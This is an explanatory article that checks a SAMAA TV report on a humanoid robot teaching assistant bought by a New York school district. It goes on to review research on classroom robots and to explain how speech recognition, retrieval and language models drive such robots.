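# Humanoid robot teaching assistants: the New York robot reported by Pakistan's SAMAA TV, and Pakistan's own

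## What SAMAA TV reported and which school it meant

On 21 July 2026, the Pakistani news broadcaster SAMAA TV published an article about a humanoid robot meant for a high school in New York State. No country appears in the headline, "AI-powered humanoid robot introduced as teaching assistant", so anyone who read only the headline could reasonably have assumed the school was in Pakistan. The article's first sentence places the school in "New York, United States".

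A humanoid robot teaching assistant has a humanlike body, talks with pupils and helps the teacher during lessons. SAMAA TV did not name the school, the robot or the manufacturer, but the price, hair, motionless legs and school subjects it reported all match Sally, a robot that Salamanca High School's district had agreed to buy from the robotics company Realbotix. The small rural district is on the Seneca Nation's reservation in western New York.

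"New York" here means the state, though SAMAA TV was vague about this. Salamanca is near the Pennsylvania line, and its school district has about 1,300 pupils. *Humanoid robot to teach 11th and 12th grade students for first time*, from the Belarusian outlet SB News, wrongly placed the robot in the schools of New York City, the largest district in the country. SB News got the story from the Russian agency TASS, which got it from a post on X about "the New York school district".

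### The claims, one by one

Most of the article is accurate. The best source to check it against is Manno's *Rural NY School District Will Be One of First* (2026), which the nonprofit newsroom New York Focus published a week earlier, on 14 July. Melissa Manno used the purchase contract, an interview with Realbotix's chief executive, Andrew Kiguel, and written answers from the district's superintendent, Mark Beehler.

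SAMAA TV reported that the robot cost "about $57,600", which is the contract's $57,590, rounded. But that sum also paid for a program that lets pupils talk on their laptops to an on-screen version of the robot. Kiguel told Manno that the price was discounted, and the company's website listed the same model from $95,000, so $57,600 is a poor guide to what another school would pay.

According to SAMAA TV, the pupils are in Year 12 and Year 13, but no New York school has a Year 13. These are the English names for the last two years of secondary school, when pupils are 16 to 18, and they correspond to 11th and 12th grade in the United States and roughly to classes 11 and 12 in Pakistan. The English numbering suggests that SAMAA TV's web desk was working from a British account, though the article credits none. Manno mentioned the high school's AI and robotics courses but gave no grades. In the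 American press, Gentry wrote in *School Sparks Debate After Buying Humanoid Robot Teacher* that the robot would start in September in coding, robotics and AI classes for 11th and 12th graders. Even that somewhat overstates the number of pupils. Salamanca City Central School District's own announcement, *Preparing Students for Tomorrow While Keeping Learning at the Center*, refers to "a small group of students" in courses that use a curriculum from Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

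SAMAA TV's description of the robot's body needs little correction. Kiguel told Manno that the robot had silicone skin and long brown hair, and that it would stay seated while moving its upper body and face. The Associated Press article *An Upstate New York school district bought a $60K robot teacher* (Marcelo, 2026) confirmed that Sally would have "nonworking legs" but would be able to move her arms and hands. SAMAA TV left out only the moving face, which matters more than the hair because facial expression is a large part of what buyers of such robots pay for.

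SAMAA TV also reported that the robot would push pupils to think for themselves instead of giving direct answers. The claim came from the district, which wrote in its announcement that the robot "guides them through the learning process". As of July this was only a design aim, because no pupil had yet used the robot. It also fits loosely with Beehler's own example of a use for Sally, as Marcelo quoted it. If a pupil does not know what an Arduino board is (a small programmable circuit board, common in beginners' electronics), "Ask Sally and she can explain it." That would be a direct answer, though a sensible one. Only use in class could show whether the software would hold back when a pupil wanted a finished piece of homework.

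SAMAA TV's privacy claims need the most care because it presented the district's assurances as fact. It said the system has no internet connection, collects no personal information from pupils and records neither voice nor video. Manno attributed the first claim to Beehler, who called the product a closed system, meaning one that works only from approved material and without the public internet. Manno also reported that Salamanca's robot would lack the recording and facial recognition features that other Realbotix robots have.

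The phrase "does not collect personal information" is harder to reconcile with the rest of Manno's report. Kiguel told her that each pupil would give the robot an identification code, which would open that pupil's learning data, including earlier conversations with the on-screen version. The robot could then offer to continue from the previous day. The system would also automatically alert school administrators to mentions of suicide, self-harm or other flagged terms. Such a system keeps a record of what each pupil has typed or said, even if the record identifies the pupil by a code instead of a name. Realbotix was later more exact, telling the Associated Press that any "student-linked information" would stay encrypted and under the district's control, as Marcelo reported. The defensible version of the claim is therefore that the manufacturer would not receive pupils' data, although the school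 would still hold some.

Pupils were to use the on-screen version after school hours as well as in class. The district's announcement also does not make clear whether that version runs entirely on the pupil's laptop or over a network, so "not connected to the internet" may be less accurate for the home version than for the robot.

Finally, SAMAA TV was right that there was criticism online, and by 20 July the superintendent was answering it on local television, in Beam's *Salamanca Superintendent sets the record straight on AI-powered robot* (2026). But Manno had found a debate, with some people praising the district for a forward-looking step and others asking why a community with many poor families should be the place to try it. SAMAA TV reported only that there was criticism, and because it left out the manufacturer's name, its readers could not have learned one of the main reasons for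 the criticism, the company's ties to a maker of sex dolls.

### What "introduced" meant

The most misleading word in the article is "introduced", in the headline, because it implies that the robot was already in the classroom. In July, Sally was still unfinished and not yet in the classroom. The school board had approved the purchase in June, the district had announced it, and Realbotix was, in Manno's words, "currently building the robot" for the autumn term. The SAMAA TV article uses the future tense for the robot's work in class ("will initially assist"), but it describes the machine itself in the present tense, as if it were already finished.

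Many other outlets were also unclear about whether the robot had started work. Fox News' *New York school introduces AI humanoid robot teacher Sally* uses the same verb as SAMAA TV, "introduces". The French technology site Clubic went further than SAMAA TV with *Un robot professeur fait ses premiers cours devant des élèves* (2026), which translates as "a robot teacher gives its first lessons in front of pupils", although according to the article's own summary the robot joins the school at the start of the coming term.

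The district paused the project on 24 July, three days after the Pakistani article, while Realbotix was still building the robot (Manno, *Western New York School District Hits Pause on Robot Teacher Amid Scrutiny*, 2026). Pakistan's own robot teachers, such as the one in The Express Tribune's *'Miss Aini' debuts as Karachi's first AI teacher robot*, have no connection with Salamanca.

### Robots, avatars and the software behind them

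News reports on this subject use "robot", "AI teacher" and "assistant" almost interchangeably, so it is hard to tell what a school has bought.

A *humanoid robot* is a machine with a humanlike body or upper body. It need not be able to walk, and Sally could not. The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill A11693* (2026), which legislators wrote in response to the affair, does not require legs either. It applies the term to a physical device that someone designed or marketed to simulate human "appearance, expression, movement, voice, or social interaction", and that uses AI to respond to people. Because of the "or", the legal definition is wider than the everyday one, and a plastic box with a convincing human voice might well meet it.

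A *social robot* is designed to interact with people through speech, gesture or facial expression. A toy animal that chats with children is social but not humanoid, while a two-legged machine that carries crates in a warehouse is humanoid but hardly social. Sally is both humanoid and social. The distinction matters because much of the research on classroom robots concerns social robots that nobody would mistake for a person, and those results do not necessarily apply to a life-sized figure with silicone skin.

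Software produces the robot's speech. A *language model* is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to generate replies in ordinary language; ChatGPT and Gemini are built on such models. The district's account of whether the robot uses one is confusing. In its announcement, the district called the Salamanca pilot "fundamentally different" from ChatGPT, Gemini and other large language models because the robot works from locally stored content, needs no massive data center and uses about as much electricity as a laptop. These differences concern where the software runs and what material it may draw on. The robot could still contain a language model, since smaller models can run on a single computer with no outside connection.

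The robot very probably uses a language model, however, with the district's curriculum as its permitted material. A store of fixed answers could probably not do what Kiguel showed and described to Manno. Kiguel told the on-screen version that a fellow student was bullying him and that he wanted revenge, and it gave a sympathetic reply that fit his story and advised him to tell a trusted adult. He said it could also write lessons on request and translate in real time between more than 100 languages. Beehler added that Realbotix had trained the system to answer "I don't know" instead of making things up, a well-known fault of language models.

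An *AI tutor* is software, usually built on a language model, that teaches a pupil by explaining, asking questions and giving feedback. It may or may not have a robot body. An *avatar* is an on-screen character that speaks for an AI system. In Salamanca, the avatar was the laptop version of Sally. Realbotix sells its AI tutor as Optio. According to BTPM's *Salamanca schools partnering with robot developer to integrate AI, humanoid robots* (2026), Optio was to tutor pupils at home through personalized avatars trained in the district's curriculum.

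The SAMAA TV headline merged two products. In its press release, Realbotix called Optio, the software, an "AI teacher's assistant". The robot came alongside it to "enhance interactive classroom engagement and demonstrate embodied AI in education", where "embodied" means that the AI has a physical body. Most of the tutoring could go on without the robot. A pupil doing homework at home would be talking to a face on a laptop, so whether the $57,590 was well spent depends on what the body adds.

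### A teaching assistant's job and a teacher's

In New York, a teaching assistant holds a regulated post that involves teaching. The New York State Education Department's rule on support staff, *Supplemental school personnel*, distinguishes this post from that of a *teacher aide*, whose duties are mainly nonteaching, such as managing records and equipment, supervising children and looking after their physical needs. A *teaching assistant* gives "direct instructional service to students" under the general supervision of a qualified teacher. Assistants may work with one pupil or a small group on a special project, help pupils use learning materials, or tell the teacher things about a pupil that will help in planning. Some may also present parts of a lesson, as the teacher directs.

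So both teachers and assistants teach, but the teacher directs the lesson and supervises the assistant. Assistants need a high school diploma or its equivalent, a pass in a state test of teaching assistant skills, and a certificate. The New York State Education Department's *Amendment to the Regulations of the Commissioner of Education*, which the New York State Board of Regents took up in July 2025, keeps the same core description.

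No robot could hold such a post, and the district never proposed to appoint one; it called Sally an "instructional tool". But some of the planned work looks much like an assistant's. Explaining a circuit board to one pupil and giving feedback on a photographed piece of homework are both direct instruction by any normal reading. The plan also had the robot guiding the teacher. Kiguel told Manno that a teacher who lost their place in a lesson could ask the robot what came next, because it would have the district's curriculum loaded.

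The district had assured the state's education department that the robot would have no role in delivering classroom instruction. But the state's education commissioner, Betty Rosa, wrote in the letter Marcelo quoted that a recent presentation to the school board had described it as a "tutoring platform".

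## Classroom robots before language models, and what pupils learned from them

Robots were giving lessons in Japanese and Korean schools more than fifteen years before Salamanca ordered Sally. Some spoke lines that programmers had written in advance, responding when a pupil tapped a screen or gave an expected answer. Others had an operator, out of the pupils' sight, who controlled the robot and sometimes spoke through it. Researchers call the use of a hidden operator the "Wizard of Oz" method, and they used it to study how children would react to a robot that nobody could yet build.

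Researchers tested these earlier robots with thousands of learners, and a few of the tests separated the effect of the robot's body from the effect of the lesson. The robots look dated beside one with a language model, which can answer questions nobody planned for.

### Saya, Engkey and NAO

Saya, from Tokyo, was a lot like Sally, with a lifelike woman's face on a body that people had to carry into place. Hiroshi Kobayashi of Tokyo University of Science first developed it as a receptionist in 2004. Motors behind its rubber skin pulled the eyes and mouth into six expressions, from surprise to sadness. Early in 2009 Kobayashi tried it on a handful of fifth and sixth graders. Kageyama (2009) reported in *Human-like robot smiles, scolds in Japan classroom* that it could do little more than call out names and shout orders such as "Be quiet", and that a person watching through cameras controlled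 it remotely. Kobayashi said, "The robot has no intelligence." He said a made-to-order robot would cost about 5 million yen, then $51,000, which is not far below what Salamanca agreed to pay.

The children loved Saya at a science lesson that May, described in Reuters' *JAPAN: School tests out robot teachers* (2009). A ten-year-old called the lesson much more fun than regular classes, and pupils stayed behind to pinch and prod the robot's face. The school's science teacher thought a truly robotic teacher was still a long way off. Saya's developers described it more modestly, as a way for a distant teacher to lecture, watch a class and call on pupils by name. *Field trial of android-type remote class support system in elementary school* (Hashimoto, Kato and Kobayashi, 2009) reported positive effects, though the researchers were judging their own robot.

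South Korea went further, with a robot called Engkey that taught English in two different ways. In December 2010, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn carried an Agence France-Presse story about the better-known version, 29 of which were starting work in 21 elementary schools in the city of Daegu. Each was white, egg-shaped and about a metre tall, with a screen for a face. Teachers in the Philippines spoke through it, and cameras copied their expressions onto the face of a white woman on the screen. Without the teachers, Engkey could sing songs and play alphabet games. A robot cost 10 million won, then roughly $8,700, and one of the scientists behind it said Filipino teachers were far cheaper than Korean ones.

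South Korea hoped to have robots in all 8,400 of its kindergartens by 2013, although each robot could work with only eight pupils at a time, according to Education Week (2011). A 2021 OECD chapter by the robotics researchers Belpaeme and Tanaka describes a field study in 29 Daegu classrooms, which suggested that pupils' English improved, especially their speaking. But a person was teaching remotely through the robots, so the study is evidence about remote teachers.

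The other Engkey could hold a conversation by itself, within narrow limits. Lee, Noh and colleagues (2011), in *Cognitive Effects of Robot-Assisted Language Learning on Oral Skills*, set up a pretend grocery and a stationery shop in a Korean elementary school. They started with speech recognition software trained on people reading The Wall Street Journal aloud and adapted it with 17 hours of Korean children's speech. Engkey's conversations followed a plan programmers had written for one situation, such as shopping. If a pupil made a mistake, the software looked up a similar correct sentence in a collection of examples and suggested it.

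Of the 24 pupils who enrolled, 21 finished the eight-week course. Their speaking improved a great deal, but their listening did not change significantly. Lee and colleagues had no comparison class without robots, however, and eight weeks of English at about four hours a week might have improved the pupils' speaking anyway.

NAO, a 58-centimetre-tall plastic robot from the French company Aldebaran, became the standard machine for research. Ružić and Balaban found it especially prominent in their review of work on social robots in primary and secondary schools. NAO could gesture and speak prepared lines unaided, but it could not reliably understand a small child, which limited most of what researchers tried with it.

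### Effect size and the 2018 review

By 2018 there were enough trials to pool their results. *Social robots for education* (Belpaeme, Kennedy and colleagues, 2018), a review in *Science Robotics*, concluded that robots had achieved results similar to those of human tutors on restricted tasks, and attributed this mainly to the robots' physical presence. The average effect size was 0.70. In their OECD chapter, Belpaeme and Tanaka compared this with 0.79 for human tutors and 0.76 for the better tutoring software.

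An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores:

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{robot}} - M_{\text{comparison}}}{SD}$$

Here *M* is a group's average score and *SD* is the standard deviation, which measures how far pupils' scores typically lie from the average. Dividing by *SD* puts tests with different numbers of marks on the same scale. Zero means no difference, and by a common rule of thumb 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

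The formula needs a comparison group, and the result depends heavily on which one is used. The figures for human tutors and tutoring software came from comparisons with ordinary class teaching. Robot trials have used various comparison groups, including children who had no lesson, so the similar figures of 0.70 and 0.79 may not mean the same thing.

### A robot in a bag

The best test of what a robot's body adds came a year after the review. For *Second Language Tutoring Using Social Robots*, Vogt and colleagues (2019) taught English words to 194 Dutch children aged about five. They registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, so they could not search for a favourable result afterwards. Their draft of the paper, which covers 192 of the children, gives the test scores in full.

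Each child had seven one-to-one lessons of 16 to 19 minutes, covering 34 words such as "three", "behind" and "climbing". In two of the groups, NAO crouched beside a tablet on which the child played a game. NAO might ask the child, in Dutch, to touch a monkey in a cage. A recorded voice then said "one monkey" in English, and NAO repeated the word "one" and asked the child to say it. A researcher sitting behind the child had one job, which was to signal to the software whenever the child had spoken. The signal was needed because, in a pilot without it, NAO had praised children who had not repeated the word and kept waiting for others who had already answered, perhaps in a whisper. Even with the signal, NAO praised any attempt, right or wrong.

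A third group had the same lessons from the tablet alone. The robot's voice came from the tablet's speakers, while the robot ran inside a large bag, where no child seemed to notice it. The lessons were otherwise identical, so any difference in learning would have come from seeing the robot. The last group danced with NAO and had no English lessons.

After the lessons, the children took a picture test with a maximum of 54 marks, on which guessing would earn about 18. Children taught by NAO without illustrative gestures averaged 29.50 and the dancers averaged 25.03, a difference of 4.47 marks. The standard deviations were 6.13 and 6.66, or about 6.4 combined, so the effect size is about 0.70 (4.47 ÷ 6.4). If scores follow a bell curve, the average child taught by the robot did better than about three-quarters of the dancers.

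But the tablet group averaged 29.38. Compared with the tablet, the same robot's effect size is 0.12 ÷ 6.3, or 0.02, which is negligible. The robot and tablet groups still scored about the same two to five weeks later.

Gestures did not help either. In one of the robot groups, NAO acted out each word, pumping its arms for "running" or showing fingers for a number, and those children averaged 29.30. The gestures may have been hard to read because NAO has only three fingers on each hand, which it cannot move separately, and because the children saw the gestures from an angle.

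The picture test also makes the lessons look more effective than they were. When the children had to translate the 34 English words into Dutch, those taught by NAO without the illustrative gestures improved from 3.6 correct to 7.8. The dancers gained one word, perhaps from classmates or from taking the test twice, so two hours of individual tutoring added about three words.

Vogt and colleagues explained the tie by suggesting that children learned mostly from the tablet. Children looked mainly at the game, and the robot may even have distracted them from it. A robot that could understand speech would not have needed the tablet, and its physical presence might have mattered more. But no robot of the time could reliably understand a five-year-old, so the tie is still the relevant result for scripted robots. It also weakens the 2018 review's claim that robots did well largely because they were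 physically present.

### No lesson, a screen or a teacher

To see whether the Dutch result is typical, we can compare it with the newest meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), by de Winter, Dodou and colleagues (2026), in *Social robots*. They found 78 studies, with 4,819 participants, that compared learners taught by a physical robot with some other group. Their literature search ended in September 2024, so most of the robots are probably of the older, scripted kind. They criticised earlier meta-analyses for lumping different comparison groups together, and analysed each kind of group separately. The last column below converts their averages into marks on the Dutch picture test, only to give a sense of scale.

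| Comparison group | Average effect size | Equivalent in marks out of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 0.75 | 4.8 |
| An unrelated task | 0.38 | 2.4 |
| A screen | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| A human teacher, against a robot alone | −0.06 | −0.4 |
| A human teacher, against a robot and teacher together | 0.88 | 5.6 |

Comparing a robot lesson with no lesson gives an impressive number, but it shows only that pupils can learn something from a robot, as they can from almost anything. De Winter and colleagues found that scores rose between the first and final tests in nearly every study, with or without a robot, which is why the Korean before-and-after result is hard to interpret.

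For a school that already owns laptops, the comparison with a screen matters more. De Winter and colleagues called the robot's benefit over a screen modest, and results vary between trials. In Kazakhstan, children learned the letters of a new alphabet about equally well from a robot, a tablet or a teacher, although Belpaeme and Tanaka report that they liked the robot best. In other experiments, the robot's social behaviour seemed to interfere with learning.

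Even 0.20 may overstate the effect of the robot's body. In three of the four trials where the robot beat the screen most clearly, it also offered richer feedback or more activities, which the screen could have offered too. The dataset page for the meta-analysis, *Supplementary data for the paper Social robots in education* (2024), recommends changing only one thing at a time, such as the body. The Dutch trial did this and found no benefit.

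The overall average effect compared with human teachers was 0.31, but this combines two different uses of a robot. In 27 comparisons, the robot taught without a teacher, and pupils did no better than with a human. In the other 18, a teacher and a robot worked together, and their pupils did much better than those with a teacher alone, with an average effect of 0.88. De Winter and colleagues suggest that the robot takes over drills and quizzes while the teacher gives pupils more help. Salamanca proposed this arrangement, with a teacher in charge and a robot assisting, so this would be the most encouraging result in the literature if it could be taken at face value.

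An Iranian trial that Belpaeme and Tanaka describe shows why it probably cannot. For five weeks, 30 girls aged 12 and 13 learned English from a teacher alongside a small humanoid robot called Nima, while 16 others had only a teacher. The robot group's average score on a vocabulary test rose from 13.45 before the course to 39.76 after it, while the other group's rose to 30.50. That is a big difference, but comparing a teacher plus something new with a teacher alone tends to favour the new thing. The robot group also enjoyed the subject more, and the trial cannot show whether they would have enjoyed it as much in the second term, or whether a tablet running the same exercises would have done as well.

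There are also signs of wishful reporting. The average effect was 0.53 in studies from outside Europe and 0.17 in European ones, and the gap remained after de Winter and colleagues allowed for the type of comparison group. They used Google's Gemini to score how positive each paper sounded about its robot, and the non-European papers also scored higher. Researchers with good results naturally write more positively about them, so these scores alone are weak evidence of wishful reporting. De Winter and colleagues also point to a 2015 Japanese paper that reported the robot to be as effective as a human teacher, although its effect size was −0.85.

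The meta-analysis has its own weaknesses. It includes studies that did not assign pupils at random, and it gives every study equal weight, so a very small trial counts as much as the Dutch one. It also leaves out autistic learners, so it provides no evidence about robots made for them, such as Milo. Milo is a talking humanoid about two feet tall that costs around $7,500. It was on trial in 16 South Carolina school districts when Edutopia's *Can a Robot Help Autistic Children Connect?* (2019) described it.

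An earlier review, *The use of social robots in classrooms* (2021), looked only at studies in real classrooms and found 23 from two decades. None showed that robots were more effective than teachers or even other technology, and long, largely autonomous use proved hard to achieve. The later meta-analysis supports the first finding for robots working alone, and adds the more hopeful but less certain result for robots working with a teacher.

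Schools have been cautious about how they use robots. In *Social robots for education*, Ferrer and Aymerich Franch (2026) searched worldwide for real deployments and found 206 in 28 countries. Ordinary lessons with a robot assistant were not among the most common uses, which were entertainment, games with some educational content, programming lessons and psychological support.

### The novelty effect

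A robot can hold pupils' attention for a while simply because it is new. This extra interest or effort, called the novelty effect, fades with use. It can make the results of a short trial look better than they would after longer use, but it can also make them worse, because a child meeting a robot for the first time may watch the robot and ignore the lesson. According to a draft by Vogt and colleagues, when Japanese researchers put an English-speaking robot in an elementary school for two weeks in the early 2000s, most of the children lost interest in it, possibly in part because they found it hard to understand.

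To detect the novelty effect, researchers have to measure the same thing repeatedly, such as how long pupils stay with a lesson or how many tasks they finish, until well after the excitement would normally have worn off. A steady fall towards the level of ordinary lessons suggests that the early gains came from novelty. If interest drops a little but settles above that level, pupils probably like something more lasting about the robot. Researchers still need to test pupils at the end, because pupils can be interested without learning.

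Few trials have run long enough for the robot's novelty to wear off. Even the Dutch lessons took only three to four weeks, according to a follow-up, *Individual differences in children's language learning skills* (2021). Novelty is unlikely to explain all of the effect, though. De Winter and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which trials of one to four weeks produced larger effects than shorter ones. If novelty were the main cause, the shortest trials should have produced the largest effects. Longer trials also contain more teaching, which may be the simpler explanation for their results.

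*ABii at School* (Chen, Daughrity and colleagues, December 2025) reports the longest study in an ordinary school. ABii is a small commercial robot that takes children through prepared lessons. For eight weeks, researchers ran sessions with 24 pupils from two early-years classes at a poor American city school. For the next five months, the teachers decided how to use the robots. The researchers found from system logs, classroom observation and interviews that the children were still interested after the first eight weeks.

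This is decent evidence that pupils don't always lose interest in a classroom robot within two weeks. But Chen and colleagues reported engagement and opinions, not test gains, so nobody can tell from the study whether the children learned more than they would have from the same lessons on a screen. Limiting pupils' time with a robot may also keep them interested for longer. At another school with ABii, in Rock Hill, South Carolina, first graders had 15 minutes at a time with it and valued their turns, according to South Carolina Public Radio's *Robot dance parties and other lessons from elementary school in Rock Hill* (2022).

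The project's own report, *Robot-Assisted Learning and Teaching for Whole Child* (Chen, 2025), gives a franker account of the daily problems. The robots broke down a few times in a kindergarten classroom with poor Wi-Fi, and the research team and the manufacturer had to come and help. Children who were behind for their grade or had difficulty paying attention found the lessons hard, although the robot was meant to give individual help. Some pupils who were still learning English could not follow ABii's accent. De Winter and colleagues mention the same problem at an under-resourced community school elsewhere, where pupils turned to a human helper to check what a robot with a Westernised accent had said.

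## How a language model lets a classroom robot hold a conversation

Newer robots use a chain of programs in place of NAO's prepared lines and the researcher who signaled that a child had spoken. The language model is one of these programs, and many of the failures happen elsewhere in the chain.

Suppose a pupil in a robotics class asks, "Can you tell me what an Arduino board is for?"

### From the microphone to text

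The microphone picks up everything in the room, so the software first has to detect which sounds are speech and when the pupil has finished. A small program called a voice activity detector separates speech from silence. Most robots then treat a long enough silence as the end of the question. *ELLA* (2026) describes a storytelling robot for children aged four to six that ends the child's turn after 1.5 seconds of silence. If another program classifies the sentence as complete, the robot waits only half a second more.

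If a robot replies too soon after a child stops speaking, it cuts off children who have only paused to think, but a longer wait delays every reply. ELLA interrupted a six-year-old who was describing a roller coaster, and at other times it answered too late to keep the conversation going. Heisler and Becker-Asano (2025), in *Conversations with Andrea*, avoided the problem by having visitors hold down a button while they spoke to Andrea, a seated android placed in a German car museum for six days. A button would probably work well in a noisy classroom too.

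The robot's own voice also reaches the microphone. The humanoid in *PACE* (2026) stops listening while it talks so that it does not transcribe itself. Presumably, nobody can interrupt it by speaking.

A detector can discard real speech too. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser from OpenAI, on whispered English. Whisper got 10.1% of the words wrong on its own, and 51.4% when a detector first removed any sound it classed as silence. Few pupils whisper their questions, but a quiet pupil at the back of the room could have the same problem.

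The recogniser turns the remaining sound into text. Researchers usually measure its mistakes with the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

*S* is the number of wrong words (substitutions), *D* the number of missing words (deletions), *I* the number of extra words (insertions) and *N* the number of words the person spoke. Suppose a pupil asks "Can you tell me what an Arduino board is for", which is ten words, and the recogniser writes "Can you tell me what an our dino board is". It has replaced "Arduino" with "dino", added "our" and left out "for", so the rate is (1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 10, or 30%.

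That particular 30% might do no harm, because in a robotics lesson a language model would probably still answer a question about an "our dino board" correctly. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Robot-Assisted Learning of Morphological Structures* (2025) gives an example from a word game with preschool children. The recogniser turned a child's "tigel" into "dig", and the language model replied "Almost correct!" instead of treating the word as nonsense.

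A lower error rate can be worse if the error changes the meaning of the sentence. If the recogniser drops "not" from "Why does my light not turn on?", the error rate is only 14%, but the robot will explain why the light does turn on. Recognition errors in *ELLA* led the robot to imply that children were wrong when they were right. One four-year-old concluded that the robot did not want to talk to him, partly because he had missed out on an extra story after an error.

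### How often recognisers get it wrong

Most speech recognisers are trained mainly on adults' speech. In *KIRA*, Dong, Mekkoth and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them on My Science Tutor, a collection of American children's speech. Without extra training, their word error rates ranged from 13.88% to 38.12%, and a large version of Whisper did worst. After further training on children's speech, the best recogniser's rate fell to 8.84%, so developers can fix much of the problem, at least for English.

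These were fairly easy conditions. According to *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization for Whisper-Based Children's ASR* (2026), the recordings come from online tutoring sessions with 1,371 pupils in grades 3 to 5, so the children did not have to be heard over a whole class. Some of the collection's reference transcripts also contain mistakes, so a recogniser can be marked wrong for a correct transcription. *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (2025) found notably high error rates for younger children and for one-word answers, which is a problem for a robot that runs quizzes. This would have been less of a problem in Salamanca, where the pupils were nearly adults.

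Classroom noise makes speech recognition harder. In *RealClass* (2025), a recogniser trained on clean recordings got roughly 40% of the words wrong in real classrooms. In *SimClass* (2025), researchers trained one on both simulated classroom noise and real lessons, and it still had error rates of 19.63% and 28.52% on two sets of classroom recordings.

Group work may be harder still. Mansoor and colleagues tested eleven current speech recognisers on streamed recordings of audiobook sentences, made with a distant microphone while several other people talked. Error rates ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%, and most of the errors were missing words. A 2025 review, *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood*, cites an error rate of only 18% for children aged three to five in preschool classrooms, where software first identified whether a child or an adult was speaking. The studies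 used different microphones and recognisers, so it would be a mistake to settle on one figure for classrooms. A school could reasonably ask for a test in its own room while other pupils are talking.

Speech recognition accuracy for Urdu varies widely between systems. Mansoor and colleagues tested eleven on just 20 short clips, and the best had a 12.3% error rate. Several others failed on nearly every clip because they wrote the Urdu in the script used for Hindi or in Latin letters. The wrong script ruins a dictated message, but it may matter less for a robot because a language model can often read it. It could still stop the software from finding the right page in an Urdu textbook.

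Pakistani pupils often mix English into their Urdu, especially for technical words such as "Arduino board". *UrduSpeech* (ul Haq, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured Whisper's error rate at 28.9% on Urdu alone and 53.2% on mixed speech. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had error rates of 2.3% and 2.8%, but the comparison favoured it because annotators made the reference transcripts by editing Gemini's own. Gemini is probably still much better than Whisper at this, but the size of the gap is unclear from this test. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice assistant, does not give a reliable error rate for mixed Urdu and English written in Latin letters and leaves that to future work.

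The speech recognisers that fit most easily on a robot do badly in Urdu. In *Assessing the Feasibility of Lightweight Whisper Models for Low-Resource Urdu Transcription*, Antall and Akhtar (2025) measured an error rate of 67.08% for the smallest Whisper model, and 53.67% and 33.68% for the next two sizes up. In *SigmaCollab* (2025), the smallest English version had an error rate of 20.2% in live use, although on different material.

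There is even less evidence for Sindhi. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026), a recogniser for Indian languages, was trained partly on Sindhi, but its main comparison covers 17 other languages, and it does not support Urdu. A company that sells a Sindhi-speaking robot should therefore have to show its own test results.

### What the language model receives

The pupil's question is only a small part of what goes into the language model. Other software puts together a *prompt*, which is all the text the model receives before it starts to reply. For the Arduino question, the prompt might contain:

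- instructions, such as "You are helping a 16-year-old in a robotics class. Ask a guiding question before you explain";
- a passage about Arduino boards from the course material;
- the conversation so far;
- the recogniser's version of the question.

The prompt has to include the conversation so far because the model keeps no memory of it between replies. Andrea's software sent the earlier messages to ChatGPT again with every new one. On 63 occasions the conversation grew too long for the model, and the robot told the visitor that its artificial intelligence module seemed "a little bit glitchy". Realbotix promised that Sally would pick up the previous day's conversation, and its software would presumably have had to add a stored record to the prompt in much the same way.

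The software finds the course passage by *retrieval*. Before anyone asks a question, it divides the approved material into short passages and turns each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. It then turns the question into a list of numbers too and picks the passages whose lists are closest to it. The robot receptionist in *Articulated Humanoid Head for a Robot Receptionist Capable of Natural Human Interaction* (2026) converts visitors' questions into numbers this way.

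Follow-up questions need an extra step. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (Shapiro and Lindemann, 2026) describes CourseChat, a text-based tutor at a Canadian university. If a student has just read about net present value and asks, "Can you show me that with numbers?", the question contains almost nothing to search for. CourseChat first uses the recent conversation to find what "that" refers to, then searches the course materials.

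The language model writes its reply a word or part of a word at a time. Because it does not have to copy the passage, it can explain an Arduino board more simply than the textbook does, but it can also add something false.

### From text to a talking face

A content filter can check the reply before the robot speaks. ELLA uses Llama Guard 4, a separate model that flags unsafe text. If it flags a reply, the main model writes another. *ELLA* doesn't report how often the filter misses something harmful or blocks something harmless. The filter also doesn't check facts, so a reply that gives the wrong voltage for the board could easily pass. The researchers read all the prepared stories and questions before the robot went into children's homes. That is a stronger safeguard, but nobody can do it for answers the robot generates during a conversation.

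Filtering is also hard to combine with fast replies. Many robots start speaking before the language model has finished the reply, which they can't do if the filter needs the whole reply first. A filter that checks each sentence separately could let the beginning of an answer through and block the rest only after the pupil has heard that part.

Speech synthesis then turns the text into a voice, and the software matches the sounds to mouth shapes. In *PACE*, a small language model also estimates the emotion in each reply, and the software blends a matching expression with the lip movements. ELLA's main model chooses expressions and gestures from a fixed list and gives them rough timings. The list limits what the robot can do but makes the choice faster and more reliable.

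Hand movements are harder because the hands can hit something. *RoboGesture* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) generates arm and hand movements from the robot's own voice, about one second at a time. Another program then adjusts the movements to keep the robot from hitting itself, which cut the share of frames with a collision from 4.16% to 0.13%. The robot stood in place and moved only its upper body, as a classroom assistant mostly would.

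### How long the pupil waits

Each stage takes time. The table compares Andrea in 2023 with the robot that Wang and colleagues used, a Unitree G1.

| Stage | Andrea, Heisler and Becker-Asano | Unitree G1, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Silence before the robot treats the question as finished | none (button) | 0.50 s |
| Speech recognition | 0.97 s | during the silence |
| Language model | 1.34 s | 0.14 s |
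| Speech synthesis | 0.91 s | 0.41 s |
| Lips or gestures | 2.21 s | 0.58 s |
| Total | 5.43 s | about 1.6 s |

The G1 total is a rough sum. Wang and colleagues warn that the stages overlap and that communication between them takes extra time. Much of the difference between the two totals arises because their figures measure the wait for the first usable piece of output, while Andrea's software finished each stage before starting the next. Neither total includes a curriculum search or a content filter, so a classroom robot with both would probably be slower.

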